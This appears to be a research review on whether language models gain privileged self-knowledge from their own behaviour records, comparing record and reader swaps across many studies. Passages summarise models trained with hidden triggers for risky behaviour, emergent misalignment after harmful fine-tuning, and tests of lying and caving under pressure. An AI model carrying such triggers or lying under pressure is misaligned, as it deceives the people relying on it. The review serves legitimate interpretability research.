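Blandfort and Pawar gave models histories that listed measured rates of their own behaviour. For the test of caving to pressure, the history listed how often a model had abandoned correct answers in some exam subjects, and the model predicted its rate in others. With their histories, the models scored an average of 0.19, against 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst. When scores were paired by test, the models trailed it by 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.19.

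| Test | Model reading its own history | Analyst reading the same history |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Misuse of tools | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Exam accuracy | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Caving to pressure | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Answering for points | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Breaking airline policy | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| Handing the customer to a human | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.21 | 0.66 |

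The analyst's lead was largest on the test of lying under pressure, and the models were ahead by a clear margin only on the test of breaking airline policy. Models differ from one another more on the airline test than on most of the others, so private knowledge could have helped more there. But each of those correlations is based on only seven conditions, so a lead that size could easily be chance.

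Claude Sonnet 4 was always the analyst and never the subject, so this comparison can't separate its skill as an analyst from the models' access to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of their six smaller models read the histories of all six on five of the tests, giving 36 pairings of reader and subject. Every reader of a given history saw the same conversation, plus a message naming the subject model.

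Readers scored 0.24 on average with their own histories and 0.25 with other models'. With the reader held fixed, the average advantage of reading its own history was zero, and it stayed between −0.06 and 0.02 on every test. (The 0.24 is not comparable with the earlier 0.19 because it comes from fewer models and from the conditions used to choose the settings.) The six models had an equal chance to show skill as readers, so a strong reader can't explain the lack of an advantage.

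The message described the subject as another AI model even when a model was reading its own history, which might have stopped the model from using private knowledge about itself. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar compared the results with runs that omitted the message. The message changed the average score by 0.01 and helped in 13 of 30 cases.

The paper's main text says that models do not predict their own behaviour better from their own history than from another model's, which sounds like a record swap. The appendix instead describes a reader swap, in which every reader predicted the model whose history it held and no model predicted itself from another model's history. The experiment is therefore good evidence against privileged access in this setting, but it does not show how much a model's predictions about itself depend on having its own history.

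Blandfort and Pawar also compared how much each kind of reader improved when given a history, which allows for readers that start out knowing different amounts. The subjects improved by 0.13, the analyst by 0.08, and the six models reading each other's histories by 0.24. The figure for the subjects is probably too high, because it leaves out cases where a model's answers without a history never varied. This comparison also gives no sign that subjects make special use of their own histories.

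These histories contained much less than the record an assistant would build up in use. Researchers measured the rates and put a few of them in a single prompt, so the models did not have to notice, store or retrieve anything. The histories included no transcripts and did not accumulate over sessions. The six readers were smaller models such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-nano. A table of percentages gives a model much less to work with than the full transcript of a failed job. A leading model might find clues in such a transcript that an outsider would miss, because it can work through the job again and see where it goes wrong.

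Some tests also left little for private knowledge to explain. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in accuracy across exam subjects is specific to one model. If models fail at the same things, their histories are nearly interchangeable, so neither swap can reveal much.

### Histories of right and wrong answers

Researchers can also train a model on the record. Binder and colleagues did this with short answers. Xiao and colleagues did it with exam results, fine-tuning Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on about 10,000 questions, each labeled with whether a given model had answered it correctly. Each fine-tuned model then predicted whether the given model would get new questions right, without seeing the answers.

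| Predictor | Llama's results: accuracy | Llama's results: AUROC | Qwen's results: accuracy | Qwen's results: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 83.1% | 0.763 |

This is a reader swap in both directions, and Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. But the accuracy figures are weak evidence, because always predicting a correct answer would have worked about as well as either predictor. Llama answers about 78.3 per cent of these questions correctly, and Qwen about 83.5 per cent.

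AUROC is a better measure because always making the same prediction would score 0.5. The two self-predictions average 0.755 AUROC, and the two predictions of the other model average about 0.743. The gap of roughly 0.01 is close to the sampling error of a single score on a test of about 3,500 questions. A model may have a slight private advantage in predicting itself, but it would be small compared with what both predictors learned from the marked questions.

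The predictors could not see the answers because another model may be better at the subject. When Xiao and colleagues included the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers with 84.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama judged its own with 80.7 per cent. Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly, so it could detect more of Llama's mistakes. Someone reading the spreadsheet assistant's record could gain a similar advantage by checking the attached workbooks, without knowing anything more about the assistant.

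*Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides what a model represents while reading a question into public features, which any model could pick up, and private ones, such as whether it has recalled the fact. Two predictors that do equally well may both rely on the public features.

### Does it matter whose results they are?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that accuracy depended most clearly on whose history a predictor trained on. But in the comparison between Llama and Qwen, the history and the model being predicted always changed together. Predictions about Qwen were about five points more accurate than predictions about Llama, and Qwen also scored about five points higher on the exam. The gap in accuracy could therefore exist even if the predictors had learned only each model's success rate.

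Their other experiments come closer to a record swap. They trained Qwen3-8B on the histories of eight models at once and compared it with predictors trained on one model's history. The predictors saw the answers in these tests.

| Model predicted | AUROC after training on its own history | AUROC after training on eight histories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (one of the eight) | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not one of the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
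| Qwen3-32B (not one of the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

For Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, other models' histories were at least as useful as the model's own. Qwen3-8B predicted itself better when it had also learned from seven other models' histories. This shows that a predictor can learn most of this skill from other models' results. However, the eight histories together contained about eight times as many examples as one, so a single other model's history may still be less useful than the predictor's own.

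Knowing which model had answered still made some difference. Xiao and colleagues trained a version of the predictor that was given only the question and the chosen answer, and then removed the name of the model that had answered. Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 76.3 per cent, but AUROC, which measures how well the predictor separates right answers from wrong ones, fell only from 0.852 to 0.847.

They also tried placing the history in the prompt, which is closer to how an assistant would use a record. The readers were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and the subjects were Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-27B. For each new answer, the reader saw the subject's five most similar past answers with their marks. Qwen3-32B's AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.796 for Gemma and from 0.833 to 0.862 for Llama. Qwen3-8B's AUROC fell slightly for both. A capable model can therefore learn from another model's record without any training.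 But no model in this test read its own record, so the results don't show whether Llama or Gemma would have done better or worse with the same examples.

Reader swaps do sometimes favour the subject, as they did for the self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. That paper suggests that some of the advantage might come from the model's access to its written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, had an advantage too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. One such task may be predicting a feature of one's own next short answer, after the kind of training Binder and colleagues used. Models have not yet clearly shown privileged access when predicting exam results or rates of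 behaviour from a history.

### Who wrote the notes?

Many assistants store notes instead of raw logs, which makes a third swap possible. Two models can write notes on the same events, and a reader can receive either version. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured the effect of this swap with 48 invented histories and questions about the facts in them. They used the same reader throughout so that a weak reader's mistakes wouldn't be blamed on the notes.

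Both models answered more questions correctly from Qwen2.5-7B's notes than from Llama-3.1-8B's. Qwen answered 47.2 per cent correctly from its own notes and 33.9 per cent from Llama's, while Llama answered 37.6 per cent correctly from its own notes and 47.5 per cent from Qwen's. Qwen wrote better notes, which explains these results without any difference in self-knowledge. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 per cent of the evidence that the questions needed, while Llama's kept 64.5 per cent.

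The difference almost vanished when both models had to store facts in a fixed format. Accuracy then changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average when the other model had filled in the record. A record swap should therefore use raw logs, or software that writes both records the same way. If the models must write their own notes, researchers can also have each model summarise the other's log, to separate the effect of which model wrote the notes from the effect of the events.

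*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better with memories from other models than with none, but best with memories they had generated themselves. The benefit common to both kinds of memory probably comes from general coding advice and facts about the test environment. The extra benefit of a model's own memories might come from what they record about its actions, or from how it wrote them. The study measured success at coding, which an agent could improve at without getting better at predicting its own behavior.

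### Copies with the same weights

When the assistant and Model B are different models, they differ in what they learned in training, how well they read a record and how they behave. The full table can cancel out much of this, but only if the differences add together without interacting, which they may not. For instance, a model might be better at reading logs in its own style, and this would look like privileged access.

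Same-weights copies are instances of one trained model that have had different experiences. They have the same prior from training, read records equally well, and write in the same style. If a copy's forecast changes when it receives another copy's record, the record's content must have caused the change, apart from random variation that repeated runs can average out.

Suppose two copies of the assistant spend a month at different firms, each saving working notes about dates and keeping a separate log of its results. By the end, when an invoice has an ambiguous date, the first copy reads the day first 70 per cent of the time and the second does so 20 per cent of the time. When the first copy is given its own log, it forecasts that it will read the day first 65 per cent of the time. When it is given the second copy's log, it forecasts 30 per cent. The error grows from 5 points to 40, and a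 difference in training can't explain the increase because the same copy makes both forecasts.

Copies don't always differ enough for a swap to be informative. If both read dates day first half the time, their logs are two samples of the same behaviour, and swapping them won't hurt performance. Each log may still have taught its reader something true about the weights the copies share. The researchers should therefore measure the copies' behaviour before the swap, and also test a version with no record. If the copies do equally well with either log, and better than with none, that is evidence of useful memory but not of knowledge specific to one copy.

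*Cognitive Cells* (2026) lists three ways in which models with identical parameters can differ: random sampling, different inputs and diverging memories. Only lasting differences are useful in a swap, because chance variation averages out over many trials and a bias in the shared weights affects every copy.

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) provides evidence that interaction can create differences between copies of a model. Its agents all ran on one Llama 2 model and began with no personalities or memories, differing only in their positions in a simulated space. They exchanged messages with nearby agents, and these messages led to different memories and actions.

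Memory can have a large effect on such agents. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran fifty agents on the same weights, each with a different written persona and a memory it wrote for itself. The researchers then swapped memories between one strongly authoritarian agent and each of twenty others. A transplanted memory moved the recipient's answers on personality tests about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's, slightly further than a transplanted persona did. This figure may not hold for other agents or models, because every swap involved the same authoritarian agent and all the agents ran on one model.

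Swapping records could therefore change a copy's behaviour as well as its forecast. If the first copy gets all of the second copy's memory before doing the invoices, it may start reading dates as the second copy does, and its forecast of 30 per cent may turn out to be about right. The researchers should swap only the log that the copy reads for its forecast, and restore its original memory before it does the invoices.

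Copies are less useful for testing privileged access. The second copy has the same weights as the first, so it can simulate the first copy's answers just as well. A tie between the copies in a reader swap therefore can't show whether both have an advantage over other models. In their study of temperature reports, Song, Lederman and colleagues dealt with this by comparing a model's judgement of a sentence it had just written with the judgements of the same model in a separate prompt and of a different model. A memory experiment could likewise have the first copy's log read by the first copy, the second copy and several other models.

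### If an outsider could know it too

On Bem's view, what the assistant learns from its log counts as self-knowledge even if an outsider could learn it too. The objection draws on cases like hunger, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses to explain privileged access. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour.

But hunger is a present state, while the assistant's rate of misreading dates is a pattern across many jobs. Most people who know they snore learned it from someone else, and they still know it about themselves.

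The objection has some force against a model that only summarises a log. An assistant could read the log, report correctly that "this system misreads dates", and still expect to get the next ledger right, without applying the fact to itself. The invented scores in the table illustrate a test for this. Reading its own record raises the assistant's score for predicting itself from 0.20 to 0.50, but its score for predicting Model B only from 0.25 to 0.30. So the assistant applies what it has read to its own future jobs, not to AI systems in general.

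Discussing their own results, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able to look up its past behaviour could make accurate first-person statements about itself without any introspective mechanism. If another model can read the same record equally well, a developer can ask it to check the assistant's forecasts.

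## Which behaviours could training not have revealed?

A test of self-knowledge needs behaviours that differ between models and that the assistant can't already predict. If every model fails on the same spreadsheets, any model's record will improve the assistant's forecasts of its own failures, and so will general knowledge of AI systems. It's hard to be sure that the assistant can't already predict a behaviour, because a model can sometimes describe a habit that researchers have just trained into it without seeing any record of having acted on it.

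### How much is specific to one model?

Blandfort and Pawar estimate this from two numbers. The first, *r*, is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of other models across the conditions of a test. The second, *c*, is the noise ceiling. The model-specific share is

1 − (*r*/*c*)².

Dividing *r* by *c* corrects for sampling error. Squaring the result gives the share of reliable variation that the other models' average accounts for, and subtracting that from 1 gives the model-specific share. If *r* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.90, then *r*/*c* is 0.67, its square is 0.44, and the model-specific share is about 0.56. Without the correction, the model-specific share would be 0.64 because it would include some of the sampling error.

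The estimates range from about 0.04 for accuracy across exam subjects to about 0.97 for the airline help desk. The estimate for choosing answers for their points is also low, at about 0.10, while the one for demographic bias is near the top. A model's failure to predict its own behaviour is therefore much stronger evidence that it lacks self-knowledge on the airline test than on exam subjects.

Blandfort and Pawar use these figures to rank their tests and don't treat them as exact. The top and bottom of the ranking were the same in both sets of conditions, but the values depend on which other models are in the comparison. For example, adding a near-twin of the subject would raise *r* and lower the share. The share is also an upper limit, since a pattern can be real and stable even if the model could never report it. The highest figure is imprecise because each airline measure has only seven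 conditions.

The formula also ignores differences in overall level, because it is built on a correlation. Suppose the assistant fails 20 percentage points more often than other models on every kind of job. Its model-specific share could be zero, even though the higher failure rate is particular to the assistant and would show up in its record. Researchers who score forecasts by their average error should therefore also compare the models' average rates.

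### New tasks and invented games

The simplest way to elicit behaviour that the training data could not have described is to use tasks written after the data ends, because the data can't contain accounts of how AI systems performed on them. But a new ledger format still contains dates and totals, so a model that has read about chatbots misreading dates can predict errors on that format.

New tasks can also end up in the training data of later models. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so their training data may have included them. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but acknowledge that a model might still recognise a game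 from how it looks or responds. Published results create a further problem for self-prediction, because a later model can learn from them which games AI systems tend to lose without ever seeing how to play them.

Designers of invented games try to remove familiar material as well. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) requires each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, and to rely only on basic knowledge such as intuitive physics. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), models still bring strong assumptions from arcade and video games about what objects mean and what the goal is likely to be. When those assumptions are wrong, each further action can reinforce the mistake. Models with similar training may make the same wrong assumptions, so they could all fail at the same games.

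Keeping the games private prevents later models from reading about them, but it doesn't make performance on them unpredictable. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) used 20 families of unpublished games and notes that models already know many of the ideas in them, such as path finding and matching. The games' author sorted the families by difficulty before seeing any results. A model that can judge difficulty from the rules can make a reasonable forecast of its performance without any record of past results.

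Researchers need to test several models on a new task or game before they can tell whether a failure is specific to one model. They can then use the share of failures that are model-specific as a guide to which tasks to keep.

### Dispositions assigned at random

Researchers can instead take copies of the same model and randomly assign each a different disposition. Neither common sense nor the original training data could predict which disposition each copy received.

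| Assigned disposition | What could still leak in | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sampling setting | The style of the text the model writes | The software that runs the model |
| Steering vector | Detection of the vector, or a direct push towards describing it | The model's computation, but not its weights |
| Small adapter | A self-description learned along with the behaviour | The model's weights |
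| Tool that fails on certain inputs | Error messages, and common knowledge of what breaks software | The model's surroundings |

Song, Lederman and colleagues found that models judge their own temperature no better than chance, which makes it a suitable hidden setting. A record could reveal the setting if it included several answers to the same question, since a higher temperature makes answers vary more. Researchers could use one fixed temperature for all forecasts so that the style of the text doesn't reveal the setting. But any model becomes more variable at a high temperature, so a copy that learns its temperature has learned how someone is running it.

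A steering vector, like the patterns Lindsey inserted, pushes a model's internal activity towards a concept such as caution. Researchers can remove it at any time without changing the weights. Models sometimes detect these vectors. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, when asked whether it detected an injected thought, did so in 10.8 per cent of trials at one strength, with no false alarms, and named the concept in 4.6 per cent. When the researchers suppressed the model's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and correct naming to 24.1 per cent, while false alarms rose to 7.3 per cent. A model may therefore have more information about the vector than its ordinary answers suggest.

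A caution vector might also make a model call itself cautious because it pushes everything the model writes towards caution. Switching the vector off during the forecast would prevent both kinds of leak. But the forecast would then be about a slightly different system from the one making it, so it would be less clearly a self-prediction.

Researchers can easily build tools with arbitrary faults. They might give one copy of the assistant a date converter that fails on file names beginning with A to M, and another copy a converter that fails on the rest. An arbitrary rule like this is better than one about large files, which anyone would suspect. Training can't reveal the rule, so if the assistant did better with the record than without it, that would be good evidence that it used its memory. But a different model given the first converter would have the same failures. The assistant would therefore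 have learned about its converter rather than about itself, much as an agent learns the faults of a website.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original weights fixed. Of the four methods, training an adapter gives the clearest case of a disposition that belongs to the model itself, but it also carries the greatest risk that the model can describe the disposition without a record.

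### Describing a trained habit

The best-known evidence for that risk is in *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models on examples of a habit without ever naming it. In one setting, the model learned to choose the riskier of two options, though nothing in the examples marked it as risky. When the researchers asked the model about its attitude to risk in a new session, without the examples, it could often describe the habit correctly. They ran the same test with writing insecure code and with a game in which the model tries to make someone say a particular word.

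Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three settings on open models to see how little training was enough. With a minimal adapter in a single layer, models described the habit in 100 per cent of answers for risk, 85 per cent for insecure code, and 66 and 56 per cent for two versions of the word game. Much larger adapters did about as well on risk and code and somewhat better on the game. Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how the untrained models answered. Some questions offer only two choices, so guessing alone would produce many correct answers.

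Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They found that an adapter trained on risky or safe choices in Gemma 3 12B added almost the same vector to the model's activity whatever the input. Training a single steering vector directly also led the model to describe its attitude to risk. The training may simply push the model towards the general idea of risk, which then affects both its choices and what it says about itself.

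Models may be worse at describing habits that apply only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but when asked about the trigger, they did worse than the original model. Betley and colleagues had reported better results on this test. The failure is useful for a memory experiment, where an assistant that misreads dates only for certain suppliers would be a better subject than one that is careless in general.

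Whether a model describes its habit also depends on the habit. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves as more harmful after harmful training and less harmful after corrective training, though the effect was weaker in models trained on code. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a sharper split when they trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of a well-behaved AI system or a badly behaved one.

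| Training data | Chose the badly behaved system | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The results for insecure code don't contradict those of Bozoukov and colleagues, who asked about the code itself rather than the model's general character. Weckauff and colleagues add that even the accurate answers may not come from access to internal states. A model trained to give harmful advice might take on the role of a malicious assistant, which would choose the second description.

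A model may also be able to describe more of its behaviour than general questions bring out. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hundreds of different habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. When asked general questions about their behaviour, Qwen3 models of three sizes described their habits less than 10 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a separate adapter to make models report such habits, and tested it on models that hadn't been used to train it. Correct descriptions rose to 37.7 per cent for the smallest model and 77.3 per cent for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters, so the weights contained information that the general questions had rarely brought out.

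### One hundred sets of random preferences

Broad habits such as risk-taking are easy to guess, because there are only a few possibilities. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used finer dispositions. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two things of one kind. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. An option's score was

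*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is the option's value on one attribute, put on a common scale, and each *w* is the character's weight for it. The character always chose the option with the higher score. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no guide.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights assigned to that character. They then had the models make new choices and inferred from these the weights the models were using. The inferred weights correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate sessions, they asked the models to state the weights.

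| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's stated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's stated weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained model after practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Each figure is the correlation with the weights the trained model used. The second row is needed because the training was incomplete. If a model still had some ordinary preference for high ceilings, that preference would affect both its choices and a common-sense guess about them. The near-zero scores show that such guesses explain very little of the trained models' accuracy.

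The study also tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences had been neither randomly assigned nor trained. The models' stated weights matched their choices at 0.46 and 0.40, nearly as closely as for the randomly assigned preferences. But for these new characters, common sense could have produced both the choices and the reports.

The result doesn't hold for every model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models. All five learned the choices well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately, and its reports improved much later in training than its choices. In a tuned version of that model, choices correlated with the assigned weights at 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, but reports matched choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were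 0.92 and 0.83. Researchers planning a memory experiment could stop training at 1,000 steps, when the model has the disposition but can't yet describe it well.

Smaller models are riskier to use. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were negatively correlated with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues could not explain why. A record could greatly improve forecasts like these just by stopping the model from getting its preferences backwards.

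The main criticism of this kind of experiment, which comes partly from the same researchers, is that training might produce the preference and the correct report separately (Morris and Plunkett, 2025, *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*). A model trained to take risks might also store the statement "I am risk-seeking" and keep repeating it even if it became cautious. Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett's controls are strong, but note that the reports may still be stored self-knowledge.

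Atkinson and colleagues provide some evidence against complete separation between choosing and reporting. The parts of the adapter that mattered for choosing were more often the parts that mattered for reporting in models that reported accurately than in models that reported badly. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the same pattern. The two groups' scores overlapped, however, so the measure can't establish whether choosing and reporting are separate in an individual model.

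A memory experiment can leave this dispute open too, because in either case the model's accuracy would be there with an empty memory.

### Why random assignment isn't enough

Suppose researchers train an adapter that makes the assistant read ambiguous dates day first at a rate chosen randomly for each of 100 suppliers. They then score the assistant's forecasts of these rates by their correlation with the measured rates.

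| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no record | 0.05 |
| Trained copy, no record | 0.45 |
| Trained copy, placebo record | 0.50 |
| Trained copy, true record | 0.75 |

Even though the tendencies were random, only 0.25 of the copy's 0.70 improvement over the original model's score came from the information in the true record. The copy already scored 0.40 above the original model before it had any record. The placebo, which lists the same invoices without showing how the copy read them, added another 0.05.

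The placebo is especially useful here because a habit can be in the weights even when ordinary questions don't bring it out, as in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment. A page about invoices and dates might be enough to bring it out, in which case the record would improve the forecast without giving the copy any new information.

### Testing the no-record model first

Researchers can find such problems before building any records by asking the model without memory to forecast the behaviour they plan to use. The model should see the same test items as in the main experiment and answer in more than one format, including a choice between two situations, because seeing the items and the answer format both made a difference in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

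With randomly assigned tendencies, a model with no information about them should score about zero, though chance moves the score more when there are fewer tendencies. For *n* unrelated tendencies, a chance correlation has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.23 for 20 suppliers and 0.10 for 100. A score of 0.30 could easily be luck with 20 suppliers but probably isn't with 100. A score of zero with 20 suppliers also doesn't rule out a substantial leak.

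If the trained model predicts its own behaviour too well, researchers can use the original model's answers to help work out why. If the original also does well, the behaviour can be predicted from common sense, perhaps because the assignment wasn't really random or the training left some natural tendencies in place. If only the trained model does well, the training has taught it to describe the disposition, which is itself a finding about self-knowledge. The researchers could then shorten the training, make the disposition depend on a condition, or move it out of the weights.

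Researchers could also keep the behaviour and measure how much the record improves the score, if the score without the record is far enough below the noise ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.90, a no-record score of 0.45 leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a score of 0.80 leaves so little that even an excellent record might appear useless.

New tasks and games need a slightly different check, because an uninformed guess about difficulty isn't expected to score zero. This check compares the subject's forecasts for itself with other models' forecasts for the subject and with those models' measured results. Researchers should repeat the check for every new model, since a game that one model could not have read about may be in the next one's training data.

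## What if memory changes the behaviour being predicted?

Comparing forecasts made with and without a record is reliable only if the record doesn't change the behaviour being forecast. The spreadsheet assistant usually has its memory while it works as well as while it forecasts, and this can distort the comparison in two opposite ways. If the assistant copies its earlier date readings, its behaviour becomes more regular, and even a forecast that hasn't changed may become more accurate. If it learns from its mistakes instead, the record no longer matches its current behaviour, and forecasts based on that record may become less accurate.

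### Repeating the past

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, usually running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one classifies attacks on a network. Each agent retrieves the past cases most similar to the new one and uses them as examples. The more a retrieved case resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the output stored with that case, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

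Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the agents were copying. Changing what they stored gives better evidence. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| What the agent added to its starting examples | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| All its work | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
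| Work that a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Work that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

When the health-records agent stored everything, its wrong answers became examples for later questions, and it stored some of the resulting errors too. Strict selection more than doubled its accuracy compared with the starting examples alone. The network agent's accuracy changed much less. A forecast of 15 per cent for the health-records agent would be nearly right if it stored everything and 24 points too low if it stored only correct work, even though its weights are the same in both cases.

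*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the effect of past errors more directly by editing the history. The models looked up numbers and kept a running total over many turns. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. As that share rose, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Seeing its past failures would therefore make a model's forecast of failure more accurate by making further failure more likely.

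Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why. For models that answered directly, removing the history reduced the effect.

The same problem occurs in tasks other than running totals. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put mistakes into the context of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as a user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier answer. Performance fell by 38 per cent on spatial maths problems and 40 per cent on coding. It fell further when a mistake was repeated more often, and even a correct example could narrow the range of solutions a model tried afterwards. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models stuck to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it was bad as when it was good.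 According to *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), agents treat their own earlier responses as examples to imitate, and do so more as the context grows. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied three model families and six datasets and also found that earlier behaviour tends to persist.

Most of these experiments used a single conversation, so their results may not hold when a system retrieves old transcripts. Past answers also don't always push later ones in the same direction. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this shifted its answer to another, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. Across 22 open models, an earlier "yes" made a later "yes" more likely for some pairs of questions and less likely for others.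 In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the internal mechanism responsible. Researchers therefore have to measure whether memory makes their model more consistent.

### When the record goes out of date

The puzzle experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how far an agent's performance can drift from its earlier results. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40 per cent of the puzzles without memory, 58 per cent at its peak with memory, and 48 per cent after 400 steps. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the corresponding figures were 28, 40 and 18 per cent. A forecast based on DeepSeek's peak results would be 22 percentage points too high by the end.

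Memory can even make an agent fail at tasks it has solved before. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles it had solved without memory at least once in ten attempts. After the model had rewritten its notes for ten rounds, its average accuracy on these puzzles had fallen from 58.5 to 38.5 per cent. An accurate log of the earlier attempts would have led to forecasts that were too high.

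The assistant could rely on its most recent results, but the fewer it uses, the larger the sampling error. An assistant that changes quickly may never have enough current results for a precise forecast.

### Training a model on its own record

When a model is trained on the record, the training affects both its forecasts and its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured both effects for one behaviour, the bias towards answering "yes". This bias is how much more often a model endorses something when "yes" means endorsement than when "no" does. Models differ far more in this bias than in how often they agree overall, so predicting it requires knowledge of the particular model.

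The researchers fine-tuned four models on their own measured rates of answering "yes". Each training example showed the model a few questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes" to. The researchers then tested the models' predictions on 40 categories of question left out of the training, and measured the models' behaviour again. The first three columns of figures are correlations between predicted and measured bias.

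| | Original model, predicting its own behaviour | Trained model, predicting the old behaviour | Trained model, predicting its new behaviour | Shift in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict themselves better. Qwen's predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, as one would expect of a model that has learned from an outdated record. Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour much better, although Blandfort and Pawar say that it, too, partly describes its former self. Training may have moved Llama's behaviour towards its predictions, but the experiment can't establish that. Gemma's and DeepSeek's behaviour shifted least, and their predictions fit the old and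 new behaviour almost equally well.

Retraining on the new behaviour might correct Qwen's predictions, but it might also shift the behaviour again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because the training settles only when a model's behaviour matches the record it has just learned from.

Some of the apparent gain on other tests arose because the models' behaviour became easier for anyone to predict. On the demographic-bias test, the correlation between Llama's self-predictions and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical. That leaves about 0.09 that could come from Llama's knowledge of itself. The corresponding figure for Gemma was 0.29.

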